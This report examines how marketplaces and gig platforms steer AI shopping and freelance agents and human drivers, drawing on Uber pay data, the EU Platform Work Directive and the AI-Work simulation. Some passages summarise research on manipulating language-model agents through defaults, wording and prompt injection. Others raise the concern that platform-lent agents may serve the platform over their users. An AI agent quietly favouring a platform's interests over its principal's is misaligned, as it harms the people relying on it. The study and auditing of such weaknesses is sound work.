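# How Platforms and Marketplaces Steer the AI Agents That Work, Shop and Trade on Them

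## How a platform steers, and what changes when the user is software

AI agents have begun to shop, book travel, bid for freelance work and set prices on behalf of people and firms. They do much of this on marketplaces such as Amazon or Booking.com, whose owners decide what each participant sees and which rules apply. An owner can change what an agent picks without giving it any instructions, just by controlling the order of a list, the labels on it and when a price appears. Economists and regulators call this steering, and until recently they studied it in human shoppers.

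Agents still spend small sums. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period a year earlier. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them.

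### Principal, agent and platform

An AI agent is software, built on a language model or another learning system, that takes actions such as buying, bidding or pricing for a principal, the person or firm whose interests it should serve. The platform operates the marketplace or service. The principal wants the best product for the money, or the best pay for the work, and a faithful agent pursues the same thing, but the platform has other sources of income to consider.

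Commission is the most direct of them. Booking.com (2025) tells travelers in *How we work* that hotels pay it a commission after each stay, and that the size of the commission can influence where a hotel appears in the results. Two hotels that suit a guest equally well may therefore be worth different amounts to Booking.com. Advertising is another source. It brought Amazon 19.64 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, nearly a tenth of its net sales, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Some platforms also compete with their own sellers. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021), an audit of recommendations for backpacks and batteries on Amazon's Indian site, started from the observation that a platform with its own brand has a financial reason to discriminate against other brands.

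A platform needs customers to keep coming back. This gives it some interest in serving them well, because a shopper who keeps receiving bad products will leave, but also an interest in keeping them away from better offers elsewhere. *Hotels Get Worse Rankings When Listed Cheaper on Other Websites*, from the Mannheim research institute ZEW, reports that online travel agents give hotels worse positions in their recommended results if the hotels charge less on another platform or on their own website.

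The agent may also have a conflict of interest. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, distinguishes a "bring-your-own" agent, which a user carries from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends out like the shoes at a bowling alley. The lent agent has better access to the platform's data and is more likely to steer toward the platform's interests. Companies that offer independent agents also need income from them. Meta's shopping agent is free, and Landymore writes that Meta hopes to cover its costs with transaction fees. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, is concerned that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and that people may end up with products that are more profitable but suit them less (*Agentic AI and consumers*, 2026). Even an agent with no conflict of interest has to choose from pages that the platform built.

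### The levers

Steering means shifting a participant's choices through ranking, labels, prices, defaults, friction or rules, without dictating them. Much of it works through choice architecture, which is the order, prominence, timing and default settings with which a platform presents options. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) traces the term to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced it in 2008. Thaler and Sunstein call any part of this architecture a nudge if it shifts behavior without removing options or altering incentives. Steering is broader because it also includes changes to what people earn and whether they may take part.

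Most accounts begin with ranking and prominence. Expedia, a travel site, explains in *How our sort order works* that when properties have similar offers, it may rank those that pay it more above those that pay it less. Sellers can also buy sponsored placements, which are prominent positions that may or may not be labeled. Expedia labels its own "Ad".

Displayed signals include ratings, scarcity notices and endorsement badges, which mark products the platform recommends. On Booking.com, a thumbs-up icon shows that a property belongs to the Preferred Partner Program, whose members pay a higher commission. A traveler who has not read the explanation could easily take the icon as a judgment about the hotel.

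Price presentation is when and in what form a platform shows the cost. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated marketplaces for testing agents, reproduces one common form, drip pricing. Its search results show the true price of a product's basic configuration, but the price of the configuration the user asked for appears only on the product's own page.

Defaults decide what happens if the user does nothing, and they can strongly affect what people choose. In a study that Frey and Ethayarajh cite, participation in retirement plans rose from 49% to 86% when US employers enrolled new staff automatically. The shopping equivalent is an insurance add-on with its box already ticked. Friction is the extra effort a platform attaches to some choices, such as three more screens to remove that add-on.

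Reputation and pay rules act mostly on sellers and workers. When Expedia sorts properties, it counts cancellation rates, refund rates and, for vacation rentals, the host's response time, so a slow host risks losing bookings. Its Accelerator program lets a hotel temporarily pay more for more visibility. Drivers and freelancers face similar rules, such as star ratings and pay formulas.

The bluntest way for a platform to steer is to control who can use it. Booking.com shows only providers that have a contract with it, and removes those that breach the contract or fail to correct an inaccurate description. A platform can also try to keep out a customer's agent, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over such access.

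### A worked example with three laptops

Suppose a platform sells three laptops and earns a commission on each. It sorts them by their value to the user, minus the price, plus 1.2 times the commission.

| Laptop | Worth to the user | Commission | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 106 | 3 |
| B | 90 | 20 | 114 | 2 |
| C | 80 | 30 | 116 | 1 |

This ranking is the reverse of the one the user would want. An agent that inspects only the first listing buys C, which leaves the user 20 worse off than the best choice would and earns the platform 30. An agent that inspects two buys B, which leaves the user 10 worse off and earns the platform 20. An agent that inspects all three buys A, the best choice, and the platform earns 5. The platform therefore gains from this ranking only if the agent stops before inspecting all three.

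The effect of the weight on commission is hard to detect from outside. B overtakes A once the weight passes 0.67, C overtakes A at 0.8, and C overtakes B at 1. At a weight of 0.7 the order is B, A, C, so an agent that reads two listings finds A, the best laptop, but at 0.9 the order is B, C, A, and the same agent gains nothing by reading the second listing. Such a list can seem reasonable because user value always counts toward the score. A laptop worth only 40 to the user would need a commission above 63 to reach the top.

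*Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that sells two products and earns more on one of them. Some buyers, the "captives", always take the first product they see because searching further is too much trouble; others will go to a little trouble to look at the second. The platform knows which product fits the buyer better, so buyers could in principle also learn something about fit from the top position. If buyers cannot see how the algorithm works, the platform prefers to put the more profitable product first every time, and buyers then learn nothing from its position.

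In this model, disclosure helps buyers when the profitable product has a moderate chance of suiting them. But when that chance is low, the platform does better by using the top position to signal a probable bad match, which encourages buyers to keep searching. The captives, who cannot search, are left with the product they are shown.

### Steering, attacks and dark patterns

Every figure the platform shows in the laptop example could be true. Li and colleagues build their CAVEAT marketplaces around this possibility. They call an environment "incentive-misaligned" for a given decision when advancing the platform's objective can mean favoring something other than the user's best option. The same ranking rule may put the right product first for one request and far down the list for another. A platform that steers may be working as its owners intended, whereas in an attack someone deliberately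 tries to compromise the agent. One such attack is prompt injection, which means planting text on a page in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction.

To keep the two apart, Li and colleagues let their simulated shops state only facts, and the agent could find all of them before paying. They excluded fake reviews, invented former prices, false scarcity and items added to the basket unasked. Agents still bought the right product far less often than in the same shops without the steering.

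Dark patterns fall on both sides of this division. A dark pattern is an interface design that gets users to do something they did not intend or would not want. Some depend on a lie, such as a false claim of urgency. Others, such as drip pricing, can consist entirely of true statements, and regulators restrict them because the overall impression misleads. According to the CMA, the effect on people's decisions matters under UK consumer law whether a human, an algorithm or an interface produced it.

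It also matters who is steering. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, separate paid advertising, a platform's favoring of its own products, and manipulation by outsiders without the platform's cooperation. The effects can look alike to the user, but Qiu and Mei propose disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for platforms that favor their own products, and better platform security against outside manipulation.

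Some steering is useful. Any list needs an order, and putting hotels with many cancellations at the bottom helps guests. But steering meant to help buyers doesn't always do so. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies rules like the one Etsy adopted in October 2024, which gave search priority to eligible US listings with shipping charges under six dollars. In the paper's model, directing visits toward better products can lower every seller's price and leave buyers better off, if costs and the spread of buyers' tastes are the same across products. When products differ in quality, rewarding low prices more strongly can do the opposite. The reward moves visits away from expensive but better products, so buyers expect less from further search and settle sooner. Sellers then lose fewer customers by charging more, and all prices may rise.

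### How software differs from a human user

Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to resist nudges and uninformative advertising, mainly because agents can search with less effort than people. A person comparing hotels gets tired and samples a few, whereas an agent can read thousands of listings and every review. In the laptop example, an agent that reads every listing loses nothing, whatever weight the platform chooses. But this holds only if the agent keeps reading, and in the largest CAVEAT catalog a strong model often bought from page 1 of 88.

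Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Human shoppers vary, so a trick that works on one may fail on another. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, tested three models that return a choice directly, without generating text, in 600 runs each. The models took a preselected product in 97.5 to 99.9% of choices, compared with 47 to 49% in the control condition. If thousands of principals rely on one such model, whoever finds the weakness can use it on nearly all of them. Principals can also benefit from this uniformity, because a developer who fixes the weakness fixes it in every updated copy.

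Such a weakness is easy to find, because an operator can reset an agent and repeat the same test with one detail changed. Human participants remember earlier rounds and expect to be paid. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 shopping trials across 17 models, with a human comparison group of 30 people who made 50 decisions each. A platform could use this method to design pages that exploit a popular agent's weaknesses, and the agent's developer or an outside auditor could use it to find those weaknesses first.

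Agents also take in a page differently from people. Those in the experiments by Cherep and colleagues received stripped-down page code and no images, so color and photographs could not sway them, but they could still read text such as "best seller". *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes other agents that use both the rendered pixels and the page's underlying structure. An agent's protection from visual cues therefore depends on how its developer built it.

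Conversely, a change in wording that people skim past may influence a machine. Frey and Ethayarajh call such changes "mecha-nudges" and looked for them in more than six million Etsy listings. They had one language model decide which products to select, then measured how much better a second model could predict those decisions with the listing text than without it. The gain in prediction was 0.143 bits larger for listings created after ChatGPT's release than for earlier ones, over 40% of the maximum possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in how much information they got from the text. The data are observational and cannot show that sellers did this on purpose. The larger gain means that the text has become a better guide to what agents will decide, not that they select the products more often.

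Finally, someone can increase how much an agent deliberates. Halimeh and colleagues ran 3,600 agents through a simulated grocery store, where each picked one product from each of six categories. They compared agents that had reasoning switched off with agents that had it set to high. On average, more reasoning weakened the effect of preselected defaults. It also made the agents more responsive to cues about what other shoppers had chosen.

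## Uber's pay and ride-allocation systems: steering human gig workers

Uber was steering human workers long before anyone built AI agents to bid for jobs. Its drivers choose when to log in and can turn down trips, so the company can't schedule their shifts or order them to where passengers are waiting. Instead, it uses software to allocate trips, set pay, and rate and discipline drivers. Researchers call this algorithmic management, a term that dates from a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft.

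### The driver's app

Uber's app shows drivers a map of areas where passengers outnumber free cars and fares are higher, which is known as surge pricing. Uber doesn't order drivers to go to these areas, but the higher fares give them a reason to. Fares may have dropped by the time a driver arrives, because other drivers saw the same map. Drivers have also learned to use surge pricing themselves. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) cites earlier research on drivers who logged off together so that the apparent shortage would trigger a surge.

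Bonuses keep drivers on the road. A quest pays a lump sum for completing a set number of trips in a fixed period, and a streak bonus pays for several trips in a row. If a quest pays £60 for 40 trips, a £5 trip is worth £65 to a driver who has completed 39, so the driver has reason to accept almost any offer. One ride-hail driver interviewed for *Beyond Riding* (2025) said they gave up bathroom breaks because a few seconds could decide whether they got a boosted ride.

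Each offer expires within seconds. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2025), a study of Indian gig work, treats countdowns of five to ten seconds as a dark pattern because they push workers to accept a job before thinking it through. Ratings put pressure on drivers over a longer period. Passengers score each trip, and a driver whose average falls too low can lose their account. Uber calls this deactivation, and of all these methods it is the most similar to an ordinary boss firing a worker.

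### One ride offer, step by step

In its early years in the UK, Uber priced a trip by time and distance and kept a fixed commission, first 20% and later 25%, so the driver's pay rose in proportion to the passenger's fare. In February 2023 it announced "dynamic pricing" in London, and the rest of the country followed by that summer. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists inputs that include pickup and drop-off locations, time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and factors Uber has not disclosed.

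One driver described a trip for which the passenger paid £64 and the driver received £32. Uber quotes the passenger £64, sets the driver's pay and chooses which driver to offer the trip to. That driver's phone shows the £32, the route and a countdown.

The driver now has to guess whether a better trip is about to appear, while Uber can see how many other drivers are free nearby, how many passengers are looking for a car and which offers this driver has accepted before. The driver also doesn't know whether refusing a trip will affect the next offer. Another driver told the researchers that after two refusals he would start to wonder whether the system was ignoring him, and would accept the next trip whether it suited him or not. He was inferring this from a lack of offers, which could equally have been due to a lack of passengers.

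After the drop-off, the driver receives £32 and still doesn't know that the passenger paid £64. Uber removed passenger fares from drivers' earnings reports when it introduced dynamic pricing, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Around the start of 2025, it began showing drivers a weekly average of its share, but not its share of each trip.

### From drivers' accounts to a theory of wages

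In 2016, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark gave an influential early account of this imbalance, based on interviews with Uber drivers and posts in drivers' online forums. They argued that Uber controls its drivers through "information and power asymmetries" and that its talk of neutral technology obscures this control. Interviews and forum posts can show what drivers experience and how they interpret it, but they can't establish what the software does when a driver refuses a trip.

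In 2023, the legal scholar Veena Dubal extended the argument to pay. Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying people different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using formulas that rely on data about their behavior and can change at any time. Workers paid this way cannot plan their income, which Dubal compares to gambling.

In a 2024 call with investors, Uber's chief executive spoke of targeting trips according to drivers' preferences and behavior, "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Matching trips to preferences is milder than paying a driver less when the data suggest that this driver will accept less. To prove that Uber does the latter, a researcher would need to see what it offers two drivers for the same trip at the same moment. Records of completed trips don't show this, because each has one driver and one payment.

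### What drivers' own records show

Drivers' trip records can show how their pay changed. UK law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange helps drivers claim theirs. Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, combined the data of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

An Uber driver's hourly pay depends on which time counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. For example, a driver who waits 20 minutes for a £12 trip, drives 5 minutes to the pickup and 20 to the destination earns £28.80 an hour by Uber's definition and £16 by the tribunal's. Actual averages for 2020 to 2024 were similar, at £29.46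 and £15.98 an hour, before fuel, insurance and maintenance.

Average hourly pay fell on both measures after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Adjusted for inflation, pay per logged-in hour fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before to £19.06 in the year after. By Uber's definition, it fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from drivers spending more time waiting. Judging by the two sets of figures, they were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so additional drivers cost it very little and get passengers a car sooner. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year on each side, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

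Uber's average share of each fare stayed at 25%, which supports the company's statement that its cut has been stable. However, the median rose to 29%, and Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips while paying the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. Uber can earn more at the same average percentage if it takes larger cuts from more expensive trips. For example, a flat 25% of a £10 fare and a £40 fare gives Uber £12.50. If it instead keeps 10% of the first and 40% of the second, the average is still 25%, but Uber gets £17. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the records. They estimate that Uber's revenue per driver hour on trips, after driver pay but before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 in early 2022 to £11.70 in March 2023. The comparison leaves out the year between because the files for that period lack usable fares.

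The researchers' evidence that pay became harder to predict is weaker. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, using R-squared, which is 1 for perfect prediction and below 0 for predictions worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, while one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. The researchers take this drop to mean that drivers' experience had lost its value. But models trained on 2016 and 2017 predicted 2023 fairly well, at 0.68 and 0.79, which is odd if the old patterns had disappeared. By 2024, the previous year's trips predicted pay well again.

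The sample is small compared with the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and people who sign up with a campaigning group may have had more trouble with Uber than most. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the new prices from other changes, such as the influx of drivers that several participants complained about. The measurements show that these drivers earned less per hour and that Uber's share became uneven, but not how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in pay.

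### Bonus thresholds on Indian platforms

Indian gig workers reportedly believe that platforms steer them in a more targeted way, by slowing orders as they approach a bonus. Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 workers and a second group of 21 executives, business leaders and worker advocates. The claim comes from the second group's account of what workers believe, and nobody in the study timed the orders. A platform would save money by doing this, but workers close to a bonus would also be more likely to notice delays. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could use order timestamps to compare the waits of workers just short of a bonus with those of workers far from one at the same hour.

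Gig workers' pay records are hard to get. For *Forced Volatility*, Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026) built a WhatsApp chatbot so that Delhi couriers for Blinkit, a grocery delivery app, could send screenshots of their pay. Many dropped out, leaving 41 orders and 23 weekly records. Incentives made up 23.5% of weekly earnings on average. An extra kilometer added about 6.4 rupees to an order's pay, while extra minutes had no detectable effect. With so few orders, the estimate for time is imprecise. The data are compatible with up to 0.63 rupees a minute, or nearly 13 rupees on a typical order, which takes 20 minutes and pays 48 rupees.

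The team also found that incentives made up a smaller share of earnings in weeks when orders paid more. Higher base pay lowers that share even when incentive payments stay the same, so the finding does not prove the team's claim that platforms use incentives to control labor.

### Uber's defense

Uber's main answer to its critics is flexibility. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (de Jong, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) quotes an old slogan, "Drive when you want. Earn what you need," and calls it a myth that gig workers can make a living at hours that suit them, because competition and low pay push people into long, irregular hours. That seems too sweeping. Someone who drives a few evenings a week on top of another job may get what the slogan offers, though a full-time driver with a car loan probably won't.

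Uber also has a case on efficiency, because predicting who will accept a trip reduces the time lost to refusals and gets the passenger a car sooner. Drivers in the Oxford workshops attributed the faster pickups to the number of colleagues waiting unpaid, and both explanations can be true. On pay, an Uber spokesman said that reports of cuts as high as 47% do not hold when averaged over a week. One driver recalled that when he challenged the split on a trip, Uber answered that he had seen the upfront price and accepted it. That is a fair answer about the £32, but it doesn't address the £64.

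### The EU Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) gives them rights against automated management, most of which apply to both employees and the self-employed.

The directive requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters their systems use, how much each one counts and how a worker's behavior affects the outcome. This covers pay for individual jobs, so a platform would have to disclose if it slowed orders to workers nearing a bonus or penalized them for refusing jobs. The directive does not expressly require platforms to show drivers what each passenger paid.

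A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can demand an explanation of automated decisions and request a review, and the platform must answer that request within two weeks. Platforms may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work, or try to predict whether someone will join a union. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

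Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and until a state does so, a worker there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. All but four missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists alongside them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. In Germany, the upper house of parliament was still asking the government for a draft bill this fall, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) in *Employees without Employers*. The UK has left the EU, so the drivers in the Oxford study would gain nothing from the directive.

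### AI workers and their owners

An AI agent has none of these rights, because the directive defines platform work as work performed "by an individual" and its data rules protect natural persons. A company that sends agents to bid for freelance jobs, as in the simulated market AI-Work, also falls outside the definition.

A self-employed person who owns an agent is a harder case. A translator who drafts with AI, corrects the text and delivers it is still performing the work. One who leaves the whole job to an agent has a much weaker claim to be performing it, and the directive sets no threshold between the two. Even a freelancer who qualifies may lose the right to human review, because the article granting it excludes "business users", which a 2019 EU regulation defines as professionals and companies that sell to consumers through a platform. Ordinary data protection law would still cover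 personal data in the owner's account.

A driver can also keep these rights and give the disclosed rules to an agent. Wang and Fielbaum simulated this with 500 drivers in Manhattan, each represented by a language model that tried to maximize the driver's net income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to another zone. The agents declined about 80% of these offers without the rules and 25% when given the rules in the detail the directive requires. When the platform sent cars to places where it had just lost passengers, disclosure cut its profit by 3.7%, and drivers with agents gained mainly at the expense of drivers without them. When it planned moves from a demand forecast instead, its profit held steady, and drivers with agents earned more by carrying passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride.

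## AI-Work: a simulated freelance market staffed by AI agents

Platforms can use reputation and pay rules to steer AI agents that bid for work, as Uber does with its drivers. To see how agents respond to such rules, three Cambridge researchers built AI-Work, a simulated freelance site similar to Upwork or Fiverr, where most of the workers are language models (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026, *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*). They could change one rule while keeping the jobs and workers the same, which an outsider studying Uber cannot do.

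### One round of the market

A typical run lasts 100 rounds, with up to 16 jobs in each. The jobs come in four types and have budgets of roughly $4 to $10. In every round, an agent either bids or trains. If it bids, it names a price for up to five jobs, in order of preference, and can win at most three. If it trains, it earns nothing, but it closes a tenth of the gap between its current skill and perfect skill. Skill runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.4, so the first training session raises it to 0.46, and an agent needs about 17 sessions to reach 0.9.

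Nobody sees an agent's skill, including the agent. Clients see its asking price and its public reputation for that type of job. The agent sees the jobs on offer, a leaderboard of earnings, its own record and ten rounds of results, including who won each job and what reputation the winner had. In the standard version, it does not see its rivals' bids.

The platform chooses for the clients by scoring every bid with a fixed formula plus a little random noise. Each job goes to the highest-scoring bidder, unless that agent already has its maximum of three jobs and prefers them all to this one. The winner delivers work of a quality close to its skill level. It receives its full asking price however good the work is, but the quality affects its reputation.

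### The scoring formula and a worked example

In its baseline form, the formula is:

score = reputation^0.6 × (bid ÷ budget)^−0.4

Price has a weight of 0.4 in the score, and reputation has a weight of 0.6. A better reputation raises the score and a higher bid lowers it.

To calculate reputation, the platform keeps a total of good evidence and a total of bad evidence for each agent and job type. A job delivered at quality 0.9 adds 0.9 to the good total and 0.1 to the bad one. Before adding anything, the platform multiplies both totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, so that older jobs count for less. It then calculates:

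reputation = (good + prior weight × base rate) ÷ (good + bad + prior weight)

The base rate is the average of recent scores for that type of job, or 0.5 when there are none yet. The prior weight determines how heavily the platform relies on that average when it has little information about an agent. An agent with no record gets the base rate.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not results from the paper. Suppose the prior weight is 1, the base rate stays at 0.5 and the forgetting factor is 0.85. An agent starts with a reputation of 0.50 and delivers a job at quality 0.9. Its reputation rises to (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.70. A second job of the same quality in a later round brings the good total to 1.665, the bad total to 0.185 and the reputation to about 0.76.

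This agent now bids $9 for a job with a $10 budget. A newcomer with a reputation of 0.50 has to bid less than about $4.80 to beat it. If the platform raises the weight on price from 0.4 to 0.7, a bid below about $7.50 is enough. The newcomer may be just as skilled in both cases, but the weight on price changes how far it must underbid to make up for having no history.

The forgetting factor matters more as records get longer. If the established agent keeps delivering at 0.9, its reputation climbs toward 0.85, and the newcomer has to bid below 41% of the budget. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, which Chiu and colleagues used in most of their experiments with language models, the same agent's reputation levels off at 0.77, and the newcomer has to bid below 47%. Discounting past work faster therefore gives newcomers a better chance against established workers.

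### Changing the weight on price

Chiu and colleagues varied the weight on price in small markets with four agents. Two agents had ordinary prompts, and the other two were prompted to assess their own abilities, study their rivals and plan several rounds ahead. As the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the planning agents lowered their bids from 93% of the budget to 62%, and the ordinary agents lowered theirs from 91% to 67%.

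The agents were told only that clients consider both price and reputation. They had to infer from their wins and losses how much each counted, and they inferred it well enough to cut their prices by a quarter or more. A platform can therefore get AI workers to charge less without instructing them to or telling them that anything has changed.

Something similar has happened to human freelancers, through clients' own choices rather than a change to a platform's formula. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between 2021 and early 2026. After ChatGPT's release, profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the job categories most exposed to language models, while the posted hourly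 rate became more useful. A formula that gave more weight to price would have roughly the same effect.

### Showing the winning prices

AI-Work normally keeps bids sealed. When Chiu and colleagues revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents started undercutting each other. The researchers repeated the comparison in ten versions of the market, with different scoring formulas, reputation settings and training rules, and ran each version five times. In all ten versions, winning bids in the last ten rounds were lower with open prices, falling on average from 71% of the budget to 61%. Chiu and colleagues also cite a 2016 study that found open auctions depressed wages in human online labor markets, so the effect probably isn't limited to language models.

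The paper also reports that agents trained less when prices were open, which would make sense if a low price wins jobs that a good reputation used to win. The evidence for this drop is much weaker. Training in the last ten rounds fell in only five of the ten versions, and with the standard settings it rose from 14.4% of rounds to 21.4%.

In most versions, the share of rounds that agents spend training also understates how much they learn. An agent that bids and wins nothing still gains skill in the job type it most wanted, by the same amount as if it had chosen to train. Choosing to train is therefore rarely worth much, since an agent can instead ask a high price and either earn well or gain the skill anyway.

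### Paying for quality

A flat fee rewards an agent for winning a job but not for doing it well, except through its later reputation. Chiu and colleagues compared this with a contract that multiplies the fee by the quality of the work, so an agent that bids $8 and delivers work of quality 0.5 receives $4.

The paper's measure of client utility rose under this contract in all ten versions of the market, from 0.31 to 0.66 on average. Agents chose to train in 23.7% of rounds, up from 19.3%, with increases in eight of the ten versions. But in the last ten rounds, agents trained more in only four versions, less in three and the same amount in the other three.

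That change in training is small compared with the doubling of client utility. Some of the gain may come from clients paying less for poor work, which would move money from the agents' principals to the clients without improving the work. A principal whose agent is still learning would bear most of that cost.

### One agent, many jobs

A human freelancer can take on only a limited amount of work, but an operator can run several copies of a successful agent at the same time. Chiu and colleagues varied the number of jobs an agent could hold at once from one to eight. When all jobs were of similar types, a higher limit concentrated the work among the agents with the best reputations.

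The researchers measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when one participant gets nearly everything. It fell from 0.70 with one job type to 0.24 with 64, because AI-Work tracks reputation separately for each type and an agent that leads in one may be unknown in another. The agents in this test acted at random, so the concentration came from the market's rules rather than the agents' strategies.

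The same pattern was weaker among language models. Increasing the number of job types from 4 to 16 lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.66 to 0.57 in a market of 64 agents, and from 0.55 to 0.42 in a market of 32. A platform can therefore spread work more widely by dividing its jobs into narrower categories or by capping how many jobs an agent may hold. Chiu and colleagues also suggest giving lower-rated agents a better chance of a match.

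Clients might not welcome any of this. If one agent really is the best, they all benefit from being able to hire it, at least until it has so little competition that it can raise its prices.

### How the models played

Eight language models competed with two simple fixed strategies under the standard rules. Six of the ten competitors show the range:

| Competitor | Share of all earnings | Average winning bid, % of budget | Bids won | Rounds spent training |
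|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 92.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 58.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87% | 47.1% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 52.6% | 13.0% |
| "Greedy" fixed strategy | 5.2% | 80% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 18.6% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, bid little more than half the budget and won almost every job it bid on. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained more than any other model and had the highest average reputation, but earned less than GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 4 Maverick bid on high-paying jobs, rarely won them and never chose to train. The greedy strategy, which always bids 80% of the budget on the best-paid jobs, had nearly as good a reputation as Gemini but earned half as much.

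The ranking of the top models is uncertain. GPT-OSS-120B earned $727 on average and Gemini $494, but over only ten runs, and both margins of error exceed $200. The differences in bidding style are clearer. Underbidding works better in AI-Work than it would elsewhere because the agents pay nothing for computing power. An agent with real running costs might lose money by bidding 55% of the budget.

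Principals can improve their agents' results by changing the prompt. In a separate test in which every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, agents with the planning prompt each took 14.3% of total earnings, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% for agents with two standard prompts. Asking an agent to judge its own competitiveness helped most. However, a larger share for one agent leaves less for the others, so the advantage would presumably shrink if every principal used the same prompt.

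### From the simulation to a real platform

The agents in AI-Work's main experiments do no actual work; the simulation sets the quality of each job by adding a little noise to the agent's skill number. Chiu and colleagues also built versions in which models decode ciphers or put symbols in order, but those are still puzzles with a correct answer, whereas a real freelance client may change the brief halfway through or dispute the result.

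The experiments used 2025 models with minimal reasoning effort. Newer models might work out the platform's formula sooner and undercut each other faster. Or they might infer that undercutting lowers earnings for all of them, and keep their prices up. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

AI-Work also has no platform owner trying to make money. Its formula represents the clients, and it charges no commission. Suppose a real platform took 10% of each winning bid. At the average prices in the experiment, it would earn 71 cents on a $10 job with sealed bids and 61 cents with open ones. It would need about 16% more jobs to earn as much with open bids, so it would do better to keep bids sealed unless the lower prices attracted that much new business. A platform that charges a commission might therefore choose rules that favor workers over clients in order to increase its own revenue.

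Clients in AI-Work always pay what they owe, and ratings always reflect the work. *Diagon* (2026), a second simulated labor market, relaxes the first assumption. Its agents hire each other, and one of its measures is how often a buyer underpays for work that met the standard. It also has a version of surge pricing, in which the reward for an unwanted job rises until an agent accepts it.

### Live marketplaces for AI agents

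Several sites where people can hire AI agents opened in early 2026, and most of the information about them comes from their operators. The founder of one, ClawGig, announced on Product Hunt that eight agents were competing for jobs there in real time. In June the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other, as reported in PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), but a launch announcement is not evidence that anyone uses the service.

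A job on another site, market.near.ai, shows why readers should be careful with published figures about agent marketplaces. The listing, *Write blog post*, offered 20 NEAR, a cryptocurrency, and drew 12 bids. The buyer wanted a search-optimized article about agent marketplaces that used market.near.ai as a case study and gave its size as 494 agents and 2,000 jobs. Readers of the article could easily mistake those figures for independent research.

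On Upwork, the largest established freelance site, AI agents have so far mainly assisted customers. The company announced in August that a user's agent can now post a job, shortlist freelancers and draft an offer (Upwork, 2026). It had noticed agents trying to log in for their users. These agents help hire people, whereas the agents in AI-Work do the freelance work themselves.

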